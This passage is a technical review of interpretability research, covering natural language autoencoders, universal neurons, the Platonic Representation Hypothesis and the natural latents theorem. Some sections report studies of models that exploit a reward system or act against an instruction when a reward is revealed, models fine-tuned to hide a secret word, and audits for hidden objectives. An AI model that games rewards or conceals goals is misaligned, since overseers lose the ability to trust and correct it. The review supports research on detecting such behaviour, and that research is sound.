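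In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found codes of this kind in small artificial settings where the true content of every activation was known. They appeared in all five runs of standard training. To expose them, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbalizer's output. Changing the wording of details that carried a code affected the original reconstructor's output in 53–89% of cases, but the independent one's in only 8–23%. True statements still affected the independent reconstructor's output.

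The released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B had a different main problem. Its reconstruction score seems to depend mainly on an explanation's general meaning, so a detail can be false without lowering the score. Dingeto changed one specific claim at a time and detected an effect on the score for only about 2% of 1,517 claims, though the real share is probably higher because the test is not very sensitive. Paraphrasing the explanations left the score largely intact, while hiding their content words destroyed it.

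### The evidence in reply

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using descriptions to form hypotheses and checking these by other means, rather than treating reconstruction as proof. As evidence for the score, removing true claims from descriptions increased the reconstruction error more than removing false ones, though not consistently. Šekrst and Geld answer that these were all claims about the input text, so the result doesn't show whether a claim about the model's reasoning is correct.

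Interventions are more convincing. In one experiment, a prompt asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but also revealed a reward for even ones. The model usually gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the resulting difference, as in the rabbit example. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and they could not reproduce it through the public version of the model. In another case, descriptions suggested that an early version of Opus 4.6 took an English-speaking user for a Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

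Šekrst and Geld accept that these cases connect the activation to the behaviour. They question the further claim that the activation is a *belief* about rewards, since a representation of the instructions might respond to steering in the same way. They propose using the rabbit procedure as a routine test, in which researchers edit the explanatory part of a description, steer the model with the difference and see whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. They are right about what the reconstruction score measures, but descriptions are still useful as a source of hypotheses. Hidden objectives are the hard cases, because researchers may have no independent way to check hypotheses about them.

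Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues in which NLAs did not improve predictions of whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour, compared with reading the transcript alone. They suggest that activations may contain little information about such hypothetical cases. Better reconstruction also doesn't guarantee a more useful description. Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions became less informative about mathematical methods and the periods of books later in training, while reconstruction was still improving.

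Changing the reward may help. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final phase of training in which a language model rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. This made descriptions substantially more accurate, but using the reward throughout training made them vague. Lek and colleagues point out that a description can also be informative and still earn no reward. Suppose that an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "left or right" rules out half the options, but it earns nothing because the reconstructor must make a single guess, and the average of left and right is zero. In their alternative, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor uses the description to remove noise from a corrupted copy of the activation, so descriptions that narrow the options are rewarded. On three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in usefulness while limiting the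 growth in unsupported claims.

### Repeated runs and different layers

An NLA's verbalizer generates text partly at random, so its description of the same activation changes each time, although the main subject often stays the same. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this with sums such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman". They sampled four descriptions of each resulting vector. With activations taken at the word itself, 80–87% of the descriptions named the expected word ("queen" in this example), and almost none named the subtracted one.

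As with SAEs, NLAs that fit the activations about equally well can give explanations that differ in more than wording. Lek and colleagues cite work by Zhang and Turner in which NLAs with different starting points reached similar reconstruction accuracy but differed in how plausible their explanations were. Bazzani and Mossing trained each version of their NLA with three seeds and tested whether the descriptions reveal that the model has invented a fact. The results varied too much between seeds for them to compare versions on this test.

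An NLA can also describe activations from fine-tuned copies of its target model, which share most of their weights with the original. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), copies were trained to hide a secret word, and unchanged verbalizers named it at 14–27% of token positions. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that reconstruction on lightly fine-tuned copies became noticeably worse only for the largest of four models.

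Descriptions also differ between layers. In the audit of the model that exploited its reward system, NLAs trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned flaws in reward models in general, while those trained on a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned only particular flaws. In tests by Torrielli and colleagues, one oracle named the secret word 41% of the time from activations three quarters of the way through the target model, but 6% of the time from activations halfway through. Such differences are not necessarily errors, since layers can contain different information.

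Bazzani and Mossing came closest to a single description for many layers. Their verbalizer reads the activations of 28 layers of Qwen3-8B at once and writes one text, from which the reconstructor rebuilds layer 24. The verbalizer picked up concepts from early layers more reliably than the single-layer version and did about as well or better on the other tests. Rebuilding five layers instead of one brought no clear benefit. But because the reward depends only on layer 24, the description may omit anything in the other layers that does not help to rebuild layer 24.

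## Whether different networks form the same representations

A dictionary trained on several networks at once produces shared latents partly because its training rewards agreement. Similarities between networks that had no influence on one another would be better evidence of universality. Researchers have looked for such similarities in single neurons and in the distances between whole activations.

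### Convergent learning and universal neurons

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained several networks separately and compared their neurons, individually and in groups. They defined convergent learning as networks arriving at features that are individually similar, or at groups of features that span similar low-dimensional spaces. The second case matters because two networks may share a space without sharing directions in it, as two SAEs sometimes do. According to *Agent Embeddings* (2018), which reused the same method, the image classifiers in the 2015 study reliably learned early features that resemble edge detectors, but sometimes differed in features closer to the meaning of an image.

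Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis in *Zoom In* (2020). Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues describe it in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) as the hypothesis that similar features and circuits form in many different models. Olah and colleagues imagined a kind of periodic table that researchers could consult when interpreting a new model.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the idea under favourable conditions. They took five GPT-2 models with the same architecture and training data but different seeds, and recorded every feed-forward neuron's activations on 100 million tokens. For each neuron $i$ in one model, they found the most correlated neuron in each of the others. They then subtracted the best correlation they could get after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer:

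$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\Bigl(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{m}\Bigr).$$

Here $M$ is the set of other models, $\rho$ is the correlation with a real neuron, and $\bar\rho$ is the correlation with a random mixture. They called a neuron universal if this excess correlation was above 0.5, a threshold they admitted had no principled basis. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 Medium met it. The share was about 1% in Pythia-160M and 4% in GPT-2 Small.

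The universal neurons usually had clear meanings. Many responded to a single word or part of a word, and 18 of the 26 letters each had a neuron for tokens beginning with that letter. Others responded to places in Canada, or to any token after a comma. Some were easier to understand from their effect on the output, such as one that made numbers between 1700 and 2050 less likely.

Comparing individual neurons may understate how much two networks have in common. Suppose three neurons in a layer of one network record the features $a$, $b$ and $c$, while three neurons in another network record $a+b$, $b+c$ and $a+c$. Later layers in the second network can recover $a$ exactly, as half of $(a+b)+(a+c)-(b+c)$. But if the features vary independently and by the same amount, no neuron in one network has a correlation above 0.71 with any neuron in the other. After subtracting the baseline, the excess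 correlation is well below 0.5, so none of these neurons would count as universal, even though both networks represent the same three features.

Gurnee and colleagues take their result as evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for most purposes, and suggest repeating the experiment with dictionaries learned by sparse autoencoders (SAEs). But SAEs trained on the same network often learn different features, so a mismatch between two networks' dictionaries may come from the SAEs rather than the networks themselves.

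In a follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) examined five GPT-2 Small models at three points during training, using 5 million tokens. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.7% after 100,000 steps to 5.7% after 300,000, and over 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint. The final figure would have been 11.3% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4% with a threshold of 0.6, so no single percentage is very informative.

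Nandan and colleagues also set neurons' outputs to zero. Removing the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, while removing all the others changed them very little. This suggests that the universal neurons matter as a group, which Gurnee and colleagues did not test, since they intervened on only a few individual neurons. But the result would also mean that GPT-2 barely needs about 94% of its feed-forward neurons, which is so surprising that I would want to see it replicated before relying on it.

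### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Another approach compares whole activations instead of individual neurons. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different objectives, data and modalities (types of input, such as images or text) are converging to "a shared statistical model of reality". Images and captions are both projections of one underlying world, like the shadows in Plato's allegory of the cave, so networks trained on either should end up representing that world.

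They suggest three pressures towards convergence. The more tasks a network must do, the fewer representations are good enough for all of them. If a best representation exists, larger networks are more likely to get close to it. Networks also tend to find simple solutions, which would stop a large network from using its extra capacity for a needlessly complicated one.

They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world. It consists of separate events, and every observation identifies exactly one event, so an image and its caption contain the same information. Consider a network that learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. In the best solution, the similarity of two observations (the dot product of their vectors) is

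$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c,$$

where $P(x_a,x_b)$ is the probability that they occur near each other and $c$ is a constant. If dogs and leads occur together eight times as often as chance would predict, their similarity is $\log 8\approx 2.1$, plus the constant. This holds whether the network sees photographs or reads captions, because the probabilities are the same. The two networks then agree on the similarity of every pair, even if their coordinates differ.

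*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that representations could not converge to a probability distribution over events, because such a distribution is not itself a representation. This is a fair criticism of the slogan, but the formula does supply a possible endpoint, a table of similarities. The more serious problem is that real captions leave out most of what a photograph shows. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof requires observations that lose no information, and that a picture cannot easily convey a sentence such as "I believe in the freedom of speech".

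### Measuring similarity

To test the hypothesis, we need a measure of similarity that ignores coordinates. A common global measure is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Let $K_{ij}$ be the dot product of the activations for inputs $i$ and $j$ in one network, after subtracting the average activation, and let $L_{ij}$ be the same for the other network. Then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}.$$

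A rotated copy of a network scores 1 because rotation preserves dot products. The score counts every pair of inputs, including unrelated ones.

Mutual nearest neighbours is a local measure. For each input, we list the $k$ inputs with the closest activations in each network and calculate the fraction that the two lists share. If the neighbours of input $a$ are $\{b,c,d\}$ in one network and $\{b,c,e\}$ in the other, the overlap is two thirds, whatever the distances. The final score is the average over all inputs.

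The measures can disagree even in one dimension. Suppose one network places four inputs at 0, 1, 3 and 7 on a line, and another places them at 0, 1, 10 and 100. Every input has the same nearest neighbours in both networks for any $k$, so the nearest-neighbour score is 1. CKA is about 0.90, because the second network stretches some distances much more than others.

Huh and colleagues chose to compare nearest neighbours after CKA had shown only a very weak trend. They compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more of 19 standard tasks had more neighbours in common. They then compared vision and language models on 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions, with $k=10$, and reported the best match between any two layers. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with vision models. The highest score was 0.16, compared with about 0.01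 expected by chance, so even the best pairs shared fewer than two neighbours out of ten. They leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with major differences left to explain.

### Correcting for size

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that larger networks can score higher on similarity measures even if their representations are no more alike. One reason is that wider networks have a higher CKA by chance. With about a thousand inputs and several thousand numbers per activation, even unrelated random activations have a CKA well above zero. Width doesn't affect the chance level for nearest neighbours, which is $k/(n-1)$ for $n$ inputs. Deeper networks also have more layers to compare, so the best match among them is more likely to be high by luck.

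Their remedy is to shuffle the pairs, so that each image goes with a random caption, and repeat the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they take the score $c$ that only about 5% of the shuffles exceed. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-c}{1-c},\,0\right).$$

For example, if a small model scores 0.40 and its threshold is 0.30, its calibrated score is 0.14. A larger model that scores 0.55 with a threshold of 0.50 has a higher raw score but a lower calibrated score, 0.10.

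Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour similarity stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that considers only short distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the models matched in which inputs were close but not in how close they were. The researchers therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge only on local neighbourhoods. They regard it as a weaker form of the Platonic hypothesis rather than a refutation, since two networks with the same overall geometry must also have the same neighbourhoods.

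### More images, fewer shared neighbours

In a collection of 1,024 images, an image's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, and some may have little in common with it. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the comparison with far larger collections. For one vision model and one language model, agreement on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 images to 0.008 with 15 million, and agreement on the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001. But when they set $k$ to 1% of each collection, agreement stayed about the same.

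This can happen, for example, when two networks sort images into the same 100 categories but arrange the images inside each category in unrelated ways. With 1,000 images there are ten in each category, so an image's nine nearest neighbours are the rest of its category in both networks, and their agreement is 1. With a million images there are 10,000 in each category. The nine nearest neighbours in each network are then an unrelated selection from the other 9,999, and the expected agreement is 0.0009. If $k$ is raised to 9,999, the agreement is 1 again.

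Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but not a representation, and that the "local" agreement that remained after calibration was also coarse. In the larger collections, agreement fell much less between two vision models or two language models than between a vision model and a language model, so the measure alone does not explain the drop.

The researchers also checked whether newer language models continued the original trend. Agreement with the vision model had levelled off when they measured capability by tests of reasoning and knowledge, but the trend partly continued when they measured it by text prediction. On ImageNet photographs, longer captions raised agreement only up to 100 to 250 words per caption, and agreement remained below that between vision models.

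I am less convinced by their claim that the models disagree in the fine detail within categories. When they compared distances only within each ImageNet class, agreement between vision and language models reached 77–85% of the level for pairs of vision models. For the averages of whole classes, it was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. So there is a gap at both levels, and it is not much larger within classes.

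### Structure, geometry and a lattice of tests

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that the contrast between CKA and nearest neighbours mixes up two differences. CKA is global and uses distances, while the nearest-neighbour measure is local and uses only which inputs are related. To separate the two differences, they needed a global measure that ignores distances.

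They used the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length. In the four-point example, the first network's tree links 0 to 1, 1 to 3 and 3 to 7. The second network's tree links the same inputs, so the trees agree completely despite the stretching. For the 204 pairs of vision and language models, the trees always shared more links than expected by chance, and larger models tended to share more. Pairs with more similar neighbours also tended to have more similar trees, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

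You and colleagues then required distances to match as well. If $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the lengths of a shared link in the two networks, relative to each network's typical long distance, the link counts as

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_X-\log D_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

instead of 1. With $\tau=0.1$, a link that is 10% longer in one network than in the other has a weight of 0.39. At this setting, the average scores fell to 39% of their original value for neighbours and 35% for trees. With $\tau=0.01$, both fell to about 6%. The scores had to fall as the requirement became stricter, but the increase with model size also flattened, which is more informative. They conclude that networks converge on structure at both scales, and much less on geometry.

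So four studies of largely the same models had reached four different conclusions. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, explain much of the conflict by treating each measure as a test and ordering the tests by strength. One test is stronger than another if every pair of networks that passes the first must also pass the second. Networks with identical distances also have the same order of distances, and networks with the same order have the same neighbours. The reverse does not hold, since the two networks in the four-point example have the same order of distances but different distances. Some tests can't be ranked against each other. For example, agreement on trees does not guarantee agreement on neighbours, and agreement on neighbours does not guarantee agreement on trees. The result is a branching order called a lattice. The Platonic hypothesis is a claim about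 agreement on the strongest tests, but the original evidence for it comes from some of the weakest.

Shi and colleagues use this to reassess the other studies:

- **Spanning trees.** Every tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and such links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared. The tree measure therefore mostly repeats the nearest-neighbour measure with $k=1$. The models shared more of the remaining links than chance would predict, but there was no clear trend with size.
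- **Larger collections.** With a fixed $k$, adding images makes the test look at shorter distances, so at least part of the fall in agreement is a change of scale.
- **Calibration.** The chance level of CKA differs between layers. When researchers calibrate the best match over all layers, the threshold follows the layer with the highest chance level, even if the best match is elsewhere. For the first LLaMA models, this turned a correlation of 0.68 between CKA and size into −0.85. At a fixed layer, either in the middle or at the end, calibration did not reverse the trend in any of the four model families.

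The first point seriously weakens the case for global convergence on structure. The third reopens the question that calibration had seemed to settle, but it rests on only three LLaMA models, too few for any trend to be statistically convincing. The trend in shared neighbours is not secure either. In the BLOOMZ family, the correlation with model size was 0.84 when Shi and colleagues clipped extreme activation values, as the original study did, and −0.92 when they did not.

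Their own measurements on larger collections support distinguishing similar networks from dissimilar ones. They increased the number of images or captions from 256 to 16,384 and kept $k$ at 10. By the typical slopes they report, each tenfold increase would leave about 27% of the agreement between a vision model and a language model, 62% of that between two vision models, and 98% of that between two Pythia models with different seeds.

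They also prove that, in an idealised setting, two common training objectives put distances in the same order but stretch them differently, much like the networks in the four-point example. This disagreement would be fairly harmless. But for the real vision and language models they measured, allowing any stretching that preserves order explained only about 0.1% more of the mismatch than a straight-line fit did, so these models disagree about the order too.

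### What shared neighbourhoods would give an interpreter

If two networks had the same neighbourhoods, someone could label a group of photographs that are close together in one network "dogs on leads" and expect the same photographs to be close together in the other. The label could also help to find the corresponding region in a new network. Sharing labels for groups of inputs would not give the networks a shared list of features, because neighbourhoods do not determine directions.

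Even identical distances would not determine which features to list. Two networks with identical distances are rotated copies of each other, apart from a possible reflection or shift, so a researcher could fit one transformation and carry a whole dictionary, including its labels, from one to the other. But the researcher would still have to choose a dictionary for the first network. The axis directions and the Hadamard directions from the earlier example can both describe the same activations exactly, and the transformation would carry either set across.

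Neighbourhoods can also differ when the features are the same. Suppose that two networks represent "dog" and "brown" along the same two directions, but the first gives "dog" a length of 2 and "brown" a length of 1, while the second swaps these lengths. If the only candidates for a brown dog's nearest neighbour are a white dog and a brown car, the white dog is nearer in the first network and the brown car in the second. The nearest neighbours differ, although one list of named features would serve both networks. The fall in agreement that Koepke and colleagues found is therefore compatible with a shared dictionary, like those researchers have trained jointly on several networks.

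The score can also miss a real difference between networks, which would worry an auditor more. If the second network weakly encoded an extra feature along a third direction, every input might keep the same neighbours. The score would then be perfect, but a list of the first network's features would omit the extra one. Comparing neighbourhoods alone cannot establish whether a particular concept must have a counterpart in another system, which is the question that motivates the theory of natural latents. It also does not show how later layers use an activation, so two networks could group all their inputs identically and still respond differently when someone removes the same named feature from both.

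## A theorem on when concepts translate between systems

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) presents a theorem about probabilistic models that gives conditions under which a concept in one system *must* have a counterpart in another, whatever the other system's internal structure. The theorem is not stated in terms of layers or activations, so it could apply to a person and a network as well as to two networks, provided both meet its conditions.

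An older version of the problem concerns goals. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent models the corridor as four positions, then learns that it has five. De Blanc searched numerically for the translation between the two models that best preserved their predictions. The best translation matched each end with the same end and split the new middle position about equally between the two old middle positions. This is sensible, but the search also got stuck at worse translations, depending on where it started, and it needed both models. Wentworth and Lorell wanted a guarantee that would cover models nobody has seen.

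### Same predictions, different variables

Suppose that two agents, Alice and Bob, observe the same data in two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$. These could be the two halves of a photograph, or measurements from two corners of a room. Both agents assign the same probability to every possible observation:

$$P_A(X_1,X_2)=P_B(X_1,X_2).$$

Each agent explains the observations with an unobserved variable, $\Lambda_A$ for Alice and $\Lambda_B$ for Bob. Statisticians call this a latent variable. It is part of a model of the world, such as a temperature that nobody measures directly, and is different from the latents of an SAE.

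The theorem uses two conditions. The first is mediation, which means that the parts are independent once we know the variable:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda).$$

The second is redundancy, which means that we can work out the variable from either part alone:

$$\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2).$$

The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of its picture, because any one patch reveals it. But the colour alone probably doesn't mediate between them, since the patches also share things like lighting. A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any moderately large chunk of the gas gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing more about one chunk by examining a distant one.

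Real variables usually meet these conditions only approximately, so each condition has an error, measured in bits. The mediation error, $\epsilon_{\text{med}}=I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)$, is the information the parts still share once we know the variable. The redundancy error, $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$, is the larger of $H(\Lambda\mid X_1)$ and $H(\Lambda\mid X_2)$, the uncertainty about the variable that remains after we see one part.

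### The theorem and its proof

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions and both of their variables mediate. Then Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever mediating variable he uses, if and only if hers is also redundant.

To see why redundancy is enough, suppose we know the value of Bob's variable. The two parts are then independent, but we can work out Alice's variable from either one and always get the same answer. Independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so Alice's variable has just one possible value for each value of Bob's.

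To see why redundancy is necessary, suppose Bob uses the first part of the data, $\Lambda_B=X_1$. This mediates trivially, because once we know $X_1$, the second part adds no information about it. Alice's guarantee has to cover this choice, so her variable must be a function of $X_1$. Bob could equally have chosen $X_2$, so her variable must also be a function of $X_2$.

The first half of the proof does not use the assumption that Alice's variable mediates. That assumption rules out uninformative variables such as a constant, which is trivially a function of anything. If both agents have natural latents over the same parts, each variable is a function of the other. The natural latent is therefore unique up to relabelling, which makes this an identifiability result.

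In the approximate version, the uncertainty about Alice's variable that remains when we know Bob's is at most

$$H(\Lambda_A\mid\Lambda_B)\le I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda_B)+H(\Lambda_A\mid X_1)+H(\Lambda_A\mid X_2)\le\epsilon_{\text{med}}+2\epsilon_{\text{red}}.$$

The mediation error is Bob's and the redundancy error is Alice's. The redundancy error counts twice because the proof recovers Alice's variable once from each part.

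### Two batches of coin flips

Suppose a coin is equally likely to have a 0.2 or 0.8 probability of landing heads. Alice's variable is this bias. The data consist of two batches of flips of the same coin.

The bias mediates exactly, because flips are independent once we know it. For redundancy, we need to infer the bias from one batch. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four, and each tail divides them by four. A batch of 100 flips with 80 heads and 20 tails therefore gives odds of $4^{60}$ to 1, or about $10^{36}$ to 1. Averaging over all possible batches gives these errors:

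| Flips in each batch | Redundancy error (bits) | Bound on the translation error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.0056 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.00000000005 | 0.0000000001 |

With 100 flips in each batch, the coin's bias is almost exactly a function of any variable that Bob could use to explain why the batches resemble each other. The error never reaches zero, because a coin with a bias of 0.2 could still land heads 100 times in a row.

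With one flip in each batch, the bias still mediates exactly, but redundancy fails. The bound of 1.44 bits is useless because the bias has only 1 bit of uncertainty. Bob's variable can also actually fail to determine the bias. If his variable is the first flip and it was heads, the bias is 0.8 with a probability of only 80%.

The guarantee therefore depends on how the agents divide the data. The same 200 flips can form two informative batches or 200 uninformative ones, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations into large chunks.

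### Concepts with more than two values

The coin example works so well partly because the bias has only two possible values. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) considers a bias that can take any value in a range. No batch can reveal such a bias exactly, so the post measures redundancy error as the information the second batch adds about the bias after we have seen the first. The second batch doubles the sample, which halves the variance of the estimate and adds half a bit of information, however long the batches are. With two possible biases, this error shrinks towards zero as the batches get longer.

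One response is to translate a coarser concept. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely and each batch has 1,000 flips. Alice's variable is whether most flips in the first batch were heads. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this, so any variable that fully explains the connection between the batches determines it to within about 0.12 bits. For batches of 200 flips, a reply to *$500 Bounty Problem* similarly suggests keeping only the first binary digit of the bias.

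However, a coarser variable explains less. In the example with 1,000 flips, the batches still share roughly 3 bits of information once we know which side came up more often in the first batch. "Mostly heads" translates well, but it is not a natural latent because it leaves most of the shared information unexplained.

*Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) relates this conflict to two older ideas in information theory. Gács and Körner looked for the most information that two people could both extract from their own data and be certain they shared. Wyner looked for the simplest variable that fully explains why the data are related. An exact natural latent exists only if these two amounts of information are equal, and a little noise is enough to make them differ. If two people see the same random bit, they can both extract 1 bit. If one person's bit has a 1% chance of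 being replaced by a random one, the two bits still have 0.955 bits of mutual information, but the two people can't extract any shared information with certainty.

*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* derives an identity for the errors that remain:

$$I(\Lambda;X_2\mid X_1)+I(\Lambda;X_1\mid X_2)=I(\Lambda;X_1,X_2)-I(X_1;X_2)+I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda).$$

The left side is the sum of the two redundancy errors, in the weaker sense of the information about the variable that each part adds to the other. The right side is the information the variable carries beyond what the parts share, plus the mediation error. Suppose two readings of a random bit disagree 10% of the time. They share 0.531 bits, but the simplest variable that fully explains their dependence carries 0.873 bits. The redundancy errors therefore add up to 0.342 bits, even though the mediation error is zero.

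Allowing some mediation error helps only to a limited extent. For two normally distributed measurements that are almost perfectly correlated, no variable can bring both kinds of error below about 0.2 bits.

### Agents that almost agree

The theorem allows for errors in the two conditions but assumes identical predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows why that assumption matters. Suppose Alice is almost certain that a channel copies a string of a million random bits perfectly, while Bob is almost certain that its output is unrelated to its input. Each gives the other's view a probability of $2^{-50}$, or about one in $10^{15}$.

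Alice's natural latent is the whole string. Bob's is empty, because he sees almost no connection to explain. Both latents meet the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit, yet they differ by a million bits of information. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agents' predictions is only about 50 bits.

This rules out the hoped-for general bound, but the agents are close only in a loose sense, because a typical observation of the channel would favour one agent's predictions over the other's by about $2^{50}$ to 1. The post suggests that another measure of closeness might work better. Two systems that agreed about nearly every observation might do better than Alice and Bob, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

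### Noisy latents and a repaired proof

Some variables, such as a coin's exact bias, stay uncertain even after we have seen all the data. Wentworth and Lorell call such a variable a stochastic natural latent if it mediates between the parts of the data and each part gives nearly all the available information about it. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) describes these latents as relatively easy to look for in datasets, by finding three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. It also presents a proof that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, there is also a natural latent that the data determine.

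That proof depended on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025), which claimed that redrawing a noisy variable using only one part of the data would increase its redundancy error at most ninefold. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a case where the error grew more than tenfold, and a later example showed that the factor has no limit. Wentworth and Lorell accepted the correction, and at one point thought it more than 80% likely that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory.

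They have since recovered much of what was lost with the faulty proof. Lorell's *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) used a different measure of error to prove a similar result, with each new error at most five times the sum of the old ones. In August 2026, *Redux* gave a new proof that a noisy natural latent implies a deterministic one. A comment on it points out that the bound must cover the errors together, because a deterministic variable that must explain just as much as the noisy one may have a far larger redundancy error. The translation theorem did not depend on the faulty proof.

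### Applying the theorem to trained networks

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* presents the conditions as a way to connect a network's concepts with a person's. But nobody appears to have published a test of both conditions on the internal variables of trained networks. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* only suggests testing a prediction of the theory on learned representations. Wentworth and Lorell cite the Platonic Representation Hypothesis as evidence that concepts converge in practice, but the similarities found so far are mostly in which inputs the networks represent as neighbours, and the networks' predictions still differ.

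Anyone running a test would also have to decide what counts as the network's variable. A single feature such as "dog" is unlikely to mediate between the two halves of a photograph, because they also share a background and a light source. But the theorem requires only Bob's variable to mediate, and this could be the network's whole activation vector. If that vector mediates, and a person can recognise the dog from either half of the photograph, then "dog" must be a function of the vector.

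This guarantee can be almost worthless, because an interpreter needs a simple translation, such as a linear probe, and the theorem doesn't limit how complex the translation can be. The raw pixels of the left half also mediate, and "dog" is a function of them too, but computing that function means recognising the dog from scratch. Bob could even encrypt the pixels, and the result would contain the same information and pass the same test, although nobody could read it without the key. Sutter and colleagues' theorem about alignment maps raised a similar problem, since a sufficiently flexible translation can do all the computation itself.

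The theorem also cannot be used to choose between dictionaries or between circuits, because it is about the information in a variable rather than the directions that represent it or the steps that produce it.

There may also be too many natural latents. Adragna notes that a collection of dogs could have one for "dog" and others for smaller groups, such as three-legged dogs with grey fur, and asks which an advanced AI system would learn. One answer is that some variables are more useful because they are natural over much larger parts of the world, but the theorem does not rank them. A related theory by Sam Eisenstat, introduced in *Condensation*, addresses this choice more directly. According to *A summary of Condensation* (2026), it provides ways to choose among whole models with latent variables, and conditions under which two agents will use the same ones.

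The redundancy condition is still a useful guide to which concepts are likely to translate. The best candidates are concepts that can be inferred from many separate parts of the data, such as the subject of a long document. A hidden objective that affects a model's behaviour only in one rare situation is a poor candidate, because most parts of the data contain no information about it. An auditor could still find it by other means, but the theorem would not guarantee that it corresponds to anything in the auditor's own model of the system.
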